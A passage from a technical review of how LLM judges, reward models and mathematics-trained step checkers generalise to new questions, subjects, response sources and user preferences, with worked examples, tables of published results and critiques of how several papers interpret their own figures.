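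They fine-tuned three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or both losses together. GPT-4o was the teacher. Each training set had 70,000 pairs for mathematics or 10,000 for MMLU-Pro, and each test set had 2,500. For the test on seen questions, they took questions from the training data and paired them with new responses. The question gap is then

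$$\text{question gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{unseen}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{seen}},$$

where Acc is consistent accuracy and the responses come from the same group of models as in training. A negative gap means that the judge did worse on questions it had not trained on.

The table shows the mathematics results for judges trained and tested on responses from the newer models. Each cell gives the percentage of consistent accuracy on seen questions, then on unseen questions.

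| Base model | No judge training | Supervised | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 / 27.8 | 46.4 / 42.2 | 43.7 / 40.9 | 65.2 / 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 28.7 / 29.1 | 43.3 / 43.9 | 64.7 / 59.2 | 67.3 / 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 37.7 / 38.0 | 50.1 / 47.7 | 79.1 / 69.7 | 81.3 / 71.1 |

Across both datasets and both groups of responses, 29 of the 30 trained judges did worse on unseen questions. The average drop was 4.9 points on mathematics and 2.8 on MMLU-Pro, where the results cover only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, a gap of up to about three points for a single judge could be due to chance, but the gaps of 8 to 10 points for Mistral-24B after DPO are too large for that.

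Singh and colleagues correctly conclude that current judges do not fully generalise to unseen questions, but this understates how much of the improvement from training carries over. Training Mistral-24B with both losses raised its consistent accuracy by 43.6 points on seen questions and 33.1 on unseen ones, so about three-quarters of the improvement transferred. Across all the judges, 82% transferred on mathematics and 88% on MMLU-Pro.

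The same calculation changes how the training recipes compare. Supervised fine-tuning had the smallest gap in nine of ten comparisons, and Singh and colleagues say it enables the best generalisation. But supervised judges also improved least in most cases, so they had less improvement to lose on unseen questions. On mathematics, 85% of their improvement carried over to unseen questions, compared with 80% for DPO and 83% for the two combined. Accuracy on unseen questions matters more than the gap when choosing a judge, and the combined recipe had the highest such accuracy for every base model on both datasets.

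Mistral-24B, the largest judge, had the largest gap in every comparison except supervised training on newer models' mathematics responses, where it lost 2.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.2. It was still the most accurate judge on unseen questions under every recipe. On mathematics, however, it carried over 78% of its improvement to unseen questions, compared with about 85% for the two smaller models, so its larger gap isn't only a result of having learned more.

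### Lost memory or lost skill

The study measures the effect of new questions, which is a smaller change than a new subject. The unseen questions come from the same collections as the seen ones, so a judge tested on a new law question was probably trained on other law questions. The drop in performance could be larger on a subject missing from the training data.

Part of the gap in accuracy between training problems and unseen ones may come from the judge remembering answers. Suppose the answer to a training problem is 84. The judge has seen correct judgements that favour a response ending in 84, perhaps with reasons that derive the number. If it later gets two new responses to the same problem, one ending in 84 and the other in 72, it can pick the right one from memory without checking the steps. On an unseen problem it has to find the error, so its accuracy can drop even if it is equally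 able to find errors in both problems.

There is some indirect evidence that knowing the answer matters this much. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested one version of JudgeLM-7B with a reference answer beside each question and another without. The first agreed with GPT-4 80.2% of the time and the second 75.9%, a difference similar to the average question gap on mathematics. But GPT-4 also had the reference answers when it produced the labels for the first version, which may have made those labels easier to predict.

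To test whether a judge relies on remembered answers or has learned to find errors, researchers could change the numbers in the seen problems so that their answers change, then collect new responses. A judge that relied on remembered answers would do no better on the altered problems than on new ones, and perhaps worse, because the remembered answers would now be wrong. If it had instead learned to find errors in that type of problem, it should do about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. The base model, without fine-tuning, should also judge the original, altered and new problems to check that they are equally hard.

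Another option is to use pairs in which both responses end in 84 but only one derives it validly. Remembering the answer would not help a judge choose between them. These pairs would also come closer to testing how well a judge assesses reasoning than Singh and colleagues' labels, which mark a response correct by its final answer alone. However, someone would have to check the derivations.

Measuring the effect of a new subject requires a leave-one-topic-out test, which MMLU-Pro makes possible. Researchers could train one judge on pairs from 13 of its 14 subject areas and another on the same number of pairs from all 14, then test both on questions from the remaining area that neither had seen. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) does something similar with a system that combines several judges, holding out one data source at a time, but a new source usually brings all three shifts at once. On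 relevance, the system beat single judges on all three held-out sources, though it did less well on a held-out collection of summaries.

### New questions and newer models' responses

Singh and colleagues also took judges trained on older models' responses and tested them on newer models' responses to the same unseen questions. All nine mathematics judges did worse on the newer responses, by 3.6 points on average, which the researchers take as a failure to generalise. But the untrained base models also did worse, by 3.5 points on average, so the newer responses were apparently just harder to judge, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are less obvious.

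A fairer comparison tests two judges on the same newer responses, one trained on older models' responses and the other on newer models' responses. Training on newer models' responses was better in every case, by an average of 4.1 points on mathematics and 2.7 on MMLU-Pro. (The text of the paper reports a gain of 7.6 points for Mistral-24B with DPO, but the gain calculated from its raw accuracies is 4.4.) Replacing an old judge with a new one lowered accuracy on older models' mathematics responses by only about one point.

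For judges trained on newer responses, the question gap averaged 5.1 points on mathematics and 3.0 on MMLU-Pro, so new questions and outdated responses reduced accuracy by similar amounts. On MMLU-Pro, the untrained models also scored about 1.2 points lower on the unseen questions, so a good part of that gap reflects harder questions. The two reductions add up when the questions are new and the training responses are outdated. With both training losses, Mistral-24B reached 81.3% on seen mathematics questions when its training responses were up to date, but 65.2% on unseen questions when its training responses came from older models. New questions account for 10.2 points of that difference and outdated responses for 5.9.

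Updating an existing judge seems to work less well than training a new one. Singh and colleagues took judges trained with DPO on older mathematics responses and trained them further on newer ones. They report that this almost removed the advantage of a new judge for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, but the new judges' raw accuracies on newer responses were still 4.3 and 3.7 points higher.

### Later judges and other training methods

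The advantage of more recent fine-tuned judges also varies by benchmark. In the comparison by Qian and colleagues, Skywork-Critic-70B, a fine-tuned judge, beat Llama-3.3-70B by 6.0 points on RewardBench and 2.8 on JudgeBench, but trailed it by 1.2 points on PPE, a large multilingual set of preferences. Qian and colleagues attribute this variation to narrow training data. The benchmarks also differ in who wrote the responses and what counts as a better response, so new subjects may explain only a small part of the variation.

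The shelf-life results may not apply to judges trained by reinforcement learning, which *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the dominant method. In the method's basic form, the judge writes its own reasons and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The judge has no teacher's text to imitate, but it can still memorize the answers to its training questions, because recalling them earns the reward.

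*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning for judges of images and text. On a benchmark that neither judge had trained on, the supervised judge's performance dropped sharply, while the judge trained by reinforcement learning still performed well. Singh and colleagues found only small gaps for supervised judges, but their unseen questions came from the same collections as the training questions, whereas this benchmark also included new task formats. The paper partly attributes the reinforcement-learning judge's performance to the reasons it writes before its verdict, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

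## Reward models outside the domains of their preference data

A reward model takes less computation to run than a judge that writes out its reasons, so developers can apply it to thousands of answers on whatever subjects users bring up. It learns from labelled pairs of responses, called preference data, which cover a much narrower range of subjects.

### Learning a score from pairs

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. If $r(x, y)$ is the score for response $y$ to request $x$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse responses in a pair, the loss is

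$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss.

Suppose a user asks why a nuclear reactor needs cooling after it shuts down. Response A explains that the fuel keeps giving off heat as its fission products decay. Response B wrongly claims that the chain reaction carries on at full power. A rater prefers A, and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$ that a rater prefers A, so the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.17.

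Both responses in a training pair answer the same request, and adding 5 to both scores would not change the loss. Training therefore never fixes the zero point of the scale, so a score of 1.2 on a physics question can't be compared with 1.2 on a request for a poem. Recognising the topic also doesn't help a reward model rank the two responses, because they share it. The topic-average shortcut that inflates pooled results for essays therefore doesn't work here, though length and style can still serve as shortcuts.

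### Picking the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a request, a reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the reward model scores even one bad answer above all the good ones, the user gets a bad answer, and as many as N − 1 of the answers could be bad ones that it overrates.

The table shows how much this matters when only one answer is good, assuming that the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with the same spread.

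| Pairwise accuracy | Picks the good answer out of 4 | Picks the good answer out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 53% |
| 80% | 61% | 32% |
| 70% | 47% | 19% |
| 50% (guessing) | 25% | 6% |

If pairwise accuracy falls from 90% to 80% on a new subject, the reward model picks the one good answer out of four 17 percentage points less often, and the one good answer out of sixteen 21 points less often. The drop is smaller when several answers are good, because picking any of them will do.

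### Explicit and implicit reward models

An explicit reward model takes the language model's activations at the end of the response, called the hidden state $h$, and multiplies them by a learned list of weights $u$, so that $r(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}$. An implicit reward model uses the probability of the response itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

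Here $P_\theta$ is the trained model and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before training. If the trained model is eight times as likely as the copy to write a response, that response scores $0.1 \times \log 8 \approx 0.21$ with $\beta = 0.1$. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives exactly the DPO loss, so any model trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model.

Several earlier studies found that implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones on new data, even when both start from the same language model and train on the same pairs. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because implicit reward models depend more on the specific tokens in a response, while explicit ones depend on its meaning, as far as the hidden state captures it.

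Suppose a model learns to prefer "Yes, I agree" to "No, I disagree" as a reply to a statement, and then has to compare the paraphrases "Certainly, that's right" and "Nonsense, that's wrong". The hidden state at the end of "Certainly, that's right" probably resembles the one for "Yes, I agree". If so, an explicit reward model that has learned to score "Yes, I agree" higher will also score "Certainly, that's right" higher.

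Training an implicit reward model to prefer "Yes" to "No" makes "Yes" a more likely opening and "No" a less likely one, but it does not help the model choose between "Certainly" and "Nonsense". Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are a single token and hidden states stay fixed during training, an implicit reward model's accuracy on unseen tokens is exactly 50%. On longer responses, accuracy can be worse than guessing. Making the trained wording of an agreement more likely takes probability away from alternative words, often including those used in a paraphrase. Making the trained wording of a disagreement less likely has the opposite effect, so paraphrases of the disagreement can become more likely.

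In a controlled experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit models were right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. Both kinds were also right every time on new statements when the responses kept their original wording. In this simple case, changing what the statements were about did not reduce accuracy, but rewording the responses reversed the implicit models' preferences.

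A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because its scores come from its own probabilities, so it might have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues reject this with a proof and an experiment. The proof shows that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.2, that factor is about 7, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer could rank every answer correctly and still have at most about a 7-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct one.

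The experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is generally thought to be hard. On new networks, implicit reward models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit reward models, but the implicit models never produced a correct route. This is convincing evidence against the rival explanation, at least as a general account.

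### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then compared the two kinds on ordinary preference data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat requests, and another on RewardMATH, a collection of maths solutions. Some of the test pairs came from *RewardBench* (2024), the public benchmark on which developers also test judges. The table gives average pairwise accuracy:

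| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same collection | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same pairs, with responses reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New pairs from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

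Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models were clearly worse than explicit ones only when the test subject matched the training subject, although their paper's title is about accuracy in general. After training on chat, the implicit models scored 10 points higher than the explicit ones on maths and code. Razin and colleagues do not settle why. A general chat collection may well include some maths and code, so these subjects may not have been fully unseen.

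After training on maths, both kinds of reward model scored near 100% on maths but near 50% on chat and code, which is little better than guessing. This suggests that they learned something specific to maths solutions. It could be a real skill, such as checking a calculation, or a shortcut, such as recognising the style of whoever wrote the correct solutions. The standard also changed, because a correct final answer doesn't determine which of two chat replies people prefer.

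Other work also finds that a change in the responses and a change in the subject have separate effects. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that implicit reward models lose up to 7% in accuracy when the responses come from a different language model. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a reward model on agent runs, which are records of a language model carrying out a multi-step task, and tests how well it separates successful runs from failed ones. On runs by a language model absent from the training data, the AUROC (the chance that a successful run scores above a failed one) was 0.795 after training on one model's runs and 0.835 after training on two models' runs. The tasks were the same, so the gain came from seeing more models. On unseen benchmarks, the reward model did no better than an untrained scorer, however many benchmarks the training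 data covered.

### A strong model that learns from a weak one

People may soon be unable to judge some of the answers that advanced models give. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model in place of the human rater and training a stronger model on its labels. They hope the stronger model will score answers better than the weak one, and in earlier experiments it often did. But those experiments mostly tested the stronger model on the same kind of data it was trained on.

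In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well student models trained on a smaller teacher's labels work on other datasets. They used three collections of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each collection, they trained a teacher with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters on half of the training data, with the original labels. The teacher then labelled the other half, and they trained a student with 8 billion parameters on only those labels. Neither model was trained on the other collections.

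These are the pairwise accuracies of the Llama students on helpfulness, in per cent. Each column has the same test pairs throughout.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 68.9 | 72.6 | 70.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 70.3 | 62.7 | 76.7 |

Students trained on a different collection from the one they were tested on were 5 to 18 points less accurate. The teachers' accuracy fell too, so much of what both had learned about people's preferences did not transfer. The students kept their advantage over their teachers, although Le and colleagues describe the drop as a failure of the students' gains to transfer. For example, the teacher trained on HelpSteer3 fell from 74.0% on that collection to 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, while its student's lead went from 1.7 points to 1.5.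 Over both model families and all six collections, students trained in the standard way led their teachers by an average of 1.2 points on the collection they were trained on and 2.4 points on the others. They beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfers.

Better labels would have improved the students' accuracy on unfamiliar collections only slightly. A strong model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached 79.3% accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. On unfamiliar collections, the students were on average 6.4 points less accurate than strong models trained on those collections' own labels. Le and colleagues attribute 5.2 of these points to the change of collection and 1.2 to the teacher's mistakes. Their proposed remedy, which keeps the student's hidden states close to those of the pretrained model, reduced the loss from the teacher's mistakes to 0.2 points.

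Results on harmlessness were much better. Surprisingly, the Llama student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored lower on that collection's test pairs (90.8%) than the students trained on Anthropic Harmless (92.7%) or on RAIL, a collection less than a third the size (95.7%). The order was the same for the other model family and for strong models trained on original labels. Whatever the cause, these reward models could score well without training data from the collection they were tested on.

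Le and colleagues acknowledge that all three shifts occur together in these tests. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, while people labelled the other two helpfulness collections. The low 54.4% could therefore be due to shorter responses or different raters as much as to new topics.

The study also measured the effect on best-of-N selection, with four answers to each UltraFeedback request. The student trained on UltraFeedback had a pairwise accuracy of 76.4% and picked the best answer for 53.6% of requests. The student trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 70.3% and 44.2%, which is 6.1 and 9.4 points lower. The student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 6.8 and 8.4 points lower than the one trained on UltraFeedback. In both cases, selection accuracy fell more than pairwise accuracy, as expected from the calculation for four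 answers, though the difference was modest.

### Benchmarks that report results by subject

Developers who want to know how a reward model does on a particular subject usually turn to a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built one from 1,865 requests, most of them unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six domains, the scorer has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The table compares the reward model with the highest overall score in their 2025 results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with a general language model acting as a judge:

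| Domain | Skywork reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answering what the user asked | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Safety | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Factual accuracy | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Maths | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Following precise instructions | 66.3% | 61.9% |

Maths is the one domain where the general model did better, probably because it could solve more of the problems itself. Experiments by Malik and colleagues support this explanation. They trained reward models from several base models on two sets of preference data. One set helped more with safety and answering what the user asked, and the other helped more with factual accuracy. In maths, the choice of set had no clear effect, but the base model mattered a great deal. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models with 70 billion. So a reward model's accuracy on a technical subject may depend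 mostly on what its base model already knows, and adding preference data on that subject may do little.

These results don't measure how much worse reward models do on unseen topics. Most of the domains are skills rather than subjects, and the maths domain also includes physics and chemistry. Malik and colleagues didn't hold any domain out of training, and the developers of the other reward models chose their own training data. A low score on precise instructions might mean that the preference data contained few such instructions, or that they are hard to check.

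Across 113 reward models, the benchmark's average score correlated at 0.87 with results on seven other tests when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. The link is much weaker when developers use the reward model to train another model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results when used for training.

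A fixed benchmark also covers only the subjects its makers thought of. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a large pool of unlabelled requests on open-ended subjects. It looks for cases on which two reward models disagree strongly, and a trusted judge needs to decide only those. Looking for failures on new subjects therefore takes far fewer verdicts. But the method can't find a mistake that both reward models make, and reward models with the same base model or similar preference data probably share many mistakes.

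### When the best response depends on the reader

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can adjust to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in style, for example in how formal, detailed or technical they are. Language models then wrote a request to suit each response, so each response is right for one request and wrong for the other three. When the task is to define armed robbery, for instance, a short, formal definition suits a user who asks for precise legal wording, while a long, casual one suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

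With this design, a reward model cannot score well by judging general quality alone. If its scores did not depend on the request, it would rank the same four responses in the same order every time. It would then order each pair correctly for one of the two matching requests and incorrectly for the other, giving a pairwise accuracy of exactly 50%.

Zhou and Li evaluated 24 scorers, including language models that they instructed to act as judges. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model. Its results by domain were:

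| | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 73.10% | 67.69% | 65.85% | 73.24% | 69.97% |
| Best of four | 56.11% | 45.19% | 41.96% | 53.38% | 49.16% |

The highest best-of-four accuracy, 49.27%, came from Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four responses at once. A scorer with a pairwise accuracy of 70% should pick the best of four about 47% of the time, which is close to the 49% observed. Zhou and Li nevertheless treat the gap between 70% and 49% as a separate weakness in selection.

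These results are better evidence about standard shift than about topic shift, because within a task the subject and the four responses stay the same and only the user's idea of a good response changes. The low figure for reasoning doesn't measure how well the reward models find errors. Zhou and Li checked the maths and code responses for correctness, so the models only had to match a style to a request. The researchers suggest that reasoning was hard because derivations and explanations of code leave less room for differences in style.

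On the same benchmark, the explicit reward model version of Tulu 3, an open-weight model, had a pairwise accuracy of 62.7%. The implicit version had 55.4%, not far above what it would get by ignoring the request. Even the best explicit reward model was sensitive to wording. When the researchers paraphrased each request twice, it ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B did so 16% of the time.

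### Writing with no answer key

Creative writing is the domain furthest from the checkable errors that make up much of reward models' training data. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of stories, poems, advertisements and other pieces in English and Chinese, all written by language models. After the researchers removed pieces with obvious errors, trained raters scored the rest for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three raters agreed on which piece was better.

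Four explicit reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, close to guessing. One of them, the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B, scored 46.8% on the English pairs and 53.5% on the Chinese ones. Fourteen language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. The paper concludes that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors, and that they need to reason in writing before they score. Its evidence for the second claim is that reward models that do so reached 81.8% accuracy.

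That figure is for one model on the English pairs. The other two reward models that reason first scored between 50% and 63%, and the average for all three over both languages is about 65%. Since judges that can reason at length also did poorly, the best model's advantage may come from its training data as much as from its written reasons. Among the explicit reward models, RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the 1,200 English pairs, far more than chance would explain.

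The paper also reports that accuracy varies widely between genres, with individual models ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where six of the seven reward models' results are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre probably had only 11 pairs, and the two figures would mean 2 and 9 correct answers. Two of the explicit reward models also have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The overall averages are still good evidence that most reward models are poor judges of creative writing, but the benchmark is too small to show which kinds of writing they judge worst.

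## Step checkers trained on mathematics and used in other subjects

Process reward models, or step checkers, score each step of a solution. Developers have trained most of them on mathematics, where errors are easiest to confirm, and then tried them on subjects such as law and biology.

### From step scores to an answer

Suppose a shop sells blazers for £60 each after a 25% discount, and the question is how much a school saved by buying 30 of them. The full price was £80, so the school saved £20 per blazer and £600 in total. A language model writes the following solution, and a step checker gives each step a score between 0 and 1:

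| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Each blazer costs £60 in the sale. | 0.98 |
| 2. The discount is 25%. | 0.97 |
| 3. 25% of £60 is £15, so the school saved £15 per blazer. | 0.20 |
| 4. On 30 blazers it saved 30 × £15 = £450. | 0.95 |

Step 3 takes the percentage of the wrong price. To get one score for the solution, the developer can multiply the step scores, which gives 0.18, or take the lowest, 0.20. With either method, one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. Averaging the step scores would give 0.78, higher than the 0.76 average for a correct solution whose steps scored 0.75, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.75. The correct solution scores much higher than the flawed one by the product (0.34) or the minimum (0.75).

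The developer can then pick the solution with the highest score (best-of-N selection) or let several solutions vote. In majority voting, the most common final answer wins and no checker is necessary. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} s_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$ and $s_i$ is its combined score. If two solutions answer £450 with scores of 0.20 and 0.25, and one answers £600 with a score of 0.75, then £450 wins the plain vote but £600 wins the weighted vote by 0.75 to 0.45.

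### Where step labels come from

For PRM800K, a widely used training set, people marked each step of solutions to mathematics problems as good, neutral or bad. This is slow and expensive. Math-Shepherd, another training set, uses a language model instead. The model finishes a solution several times from a given step, and the step's quality is estimated from the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations from step 2 reach the right answer of £600 but only one of eight from step 3 does, the solution probably went wrong at step 3.

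Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, object that this measures how useful a step is rather than whether it is correct. A model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one.

The method also needs a final answer that a program can check and that bad reasoning rarely reaches. Mathematics meets both conditions. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers and sound reasoning almost always went together on competition mathematics. When models had to say which of two responses was better, they often chose correctly but gave reasons that did not match a human critic's, at rates from 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 44% for a small specialised judge. A model can choose correctly between two responses half the time by guessing, which almost never works when the answer is an amount in pounds. Common-sense questions have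 a similar problem. In *ReTraceQA* (2025), small language models reached the right answer through flawed reasoning in 14% to 24% of cases. Other questions, such as whether utilitarianism is true, have no agreed answer against which to check the continuations.

### Mathematics checkers on fourteen subjects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well open mathematics checkers work in other subjects in *VersaPRM*. They took 150 questions from each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, removed 41 duplicates, and had Llama-3.1-8B write the solutions. The table gives the percentage of questions that majority voting over 16 solutions got right, then the change in percentage points when each vote was weighted by the lowest score a checker gave to any step in that solution. The first checker was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, and the second, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, on PRM800K. The researchers trained their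 own checker, VersaPRM, on the other subjects as well as mathematics.

| Subject | Majority voting | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 | +7.46 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | −0.13 | +0.67 | +2.93 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 | +7.93 |
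| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 | +1.47 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 | +4.30 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.15 | +0.51 | +1.02 | +4.07 |

The mathematics checkers helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and hardly at all in the other subjects shown. With 145 law questions, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM's gain of 0.35 points amounts to half a question, and its gains in history and philosophy are no larger. Math-Shepherd's gain of 1.31 points in law is about two questions. (The paper's abstract credits Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM with that gain, but the tables show that it belongs to Math-Shepherd.)

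Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM added 4.8 points to the accuracy of majority voting in mathematics, but only 0.5 in economics and 0.1 in health. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the difference, because majority voting alone was about equally accurate in the three subjects (62.4%, 62.0% and 63.4%, respectively). The same model wrote all the solutions and every question was multiple choice, so those factors don't explain it either.

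### What training on more subjects changed

To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues took up to 500 other MMLU-Pro questions per subject and had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 solutions to each. The larger Llama-3.1-70B then looked for the first bad step in each solution, using a prompt that defined good, acceptable and bad steps and gave the correct answer. The researchers labelled every step before the first bad one as correct and discarded every step after it. They used the resulting 84,098 labelled solutions to further train a checker already trained on PRM800K.

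A manual check of a small sample agreed with the labelling model on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. Without the definitions and the correct answer, agreement on the passed solutions fell to 7%. So the method needs no human marking but still depends heavily on an answer key.

VersaPRM got about 11 or 12 more questions right than majority voting in law and six more in philosophy, so better checking could clearly help in these subjects. But it had trained on all 14 subjects, so the gains are on new questions in subjects it had already seen. History, where it gained least, supplied only 81 training questions, compared with 500 for law. The amount of data can't fully explain the differences between subjects, because economics also supplied 500 questions and VersaPRM gained only 2.3 points there.

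VersaPRM might have improved only because it adapted to the multiple-choice format and Llama's writing style. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one checker on only the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. Both training sets had the same question format, solutions written by the same model and the same kind of labels. The checker trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. This is good evidence that the subject of the training data matters. It doesn't show that variety helps on a subject missing from the data, since the mixed sample covered the test subjects.

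VersaPRM was trained on many subjects, but the length of a step still influenced its scores. *CoLD* (2025) corrects for this influence, and the correction improved accuracy in several subjects, including economics, biology and philosophy.

### Step labels for mathematics only

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of reward model trained on mathematics, code and general chat. Both learned from labels for whole answers, and one also learned from step labels, made by Math-Shepherd's method, for the mathematics only. Each then picked the best of 64 solutions.

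The model with step labels consistently beat the whole-answer model on competition mathematics. On science and code questions, the results depended on its size. With 9 billion parameters, it did better than the whole-answer model on code and worse on science, and with 32 billion the results were reversed. Hou and colleagues conclude that step supervision generalises poorly, and they recommend collecting step labels for every task of interest. The reversal could also mean that the step labels made little difference outside mathematics and the order was due to chance. About 30% of the training data was code, so the code questions didn't test the model on an unseen subject.

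### Harder problems and new subjects

A step checker trained on ordinary mathematics problems may also have to check olympiad problems. Pisano and Navigli tested the same checkers on harder mathematics and on other subjects, which allows a rough comparison of the effects of difficulty and subject. A checker had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. Its F1 score is $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is its accuracy on solutions with an error and $b$ is its accuracy on solutions without one, so it can't score well by approving everything.

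All three checkers in the table start from the same Qwen mathematics model. One was trained on Math-Shepherd. The other two were trained on PRM800K, one with "neutral" merged into "good" to leave two classes, and the other with all three marks kept as graded scores.

| Test | Math-Shepherd | PRM800K, two classes | PRM800K, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.4 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
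| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 33.2 | 62.6 | 66.9 |
| Olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 13.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 7.6 | 44.3 | 53.2 |
| Mixed benchmark: mathematics | 25.8 | 47.7 | 47.5 |
| Mixed benchmark: physics | 8.3 | 28.7 | 40.0 |
| Mixed benchmark: chemistry | 9.4 | 33.2 | 29.7 |
| Mixed benchmark: biology | 2.8 | 17.7 | 21.9 |
| Mixed benchmark: medicine | 2.1 | 18.8 | 23.9 |
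| Mixed benchmark: logic | 0.6 | 8.8 | 22.4 |

PRM800K's problems come from the MATH collection. The checker trained on its graded steps lost about 14 points on olympiad problems, so much of its ability carried over to harder mathematics. The Math-Shepherd checker's ability did not carry over, since on Omni-MATH it approved 97% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 4% of faulty ones. How well a checker transfers to harder problems therefore depends a good deal on its training labels.

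Moving a step checker to harder mathematics mostly changes the texts it checks, while moving it to a new subject can also change what makes a step correct. An olympiad solution is longer than a school one and its errors are subtler, but the same rules of algebra decide whether a step follows. In the terms of Ben-David's bound, harder problems increase the divergence between the training and test texts but leave the labelling rule mostly unchanged. A step in a legal argument, however, may be right only because a court once decided so, which a checker would not learn from training on harder algebra.

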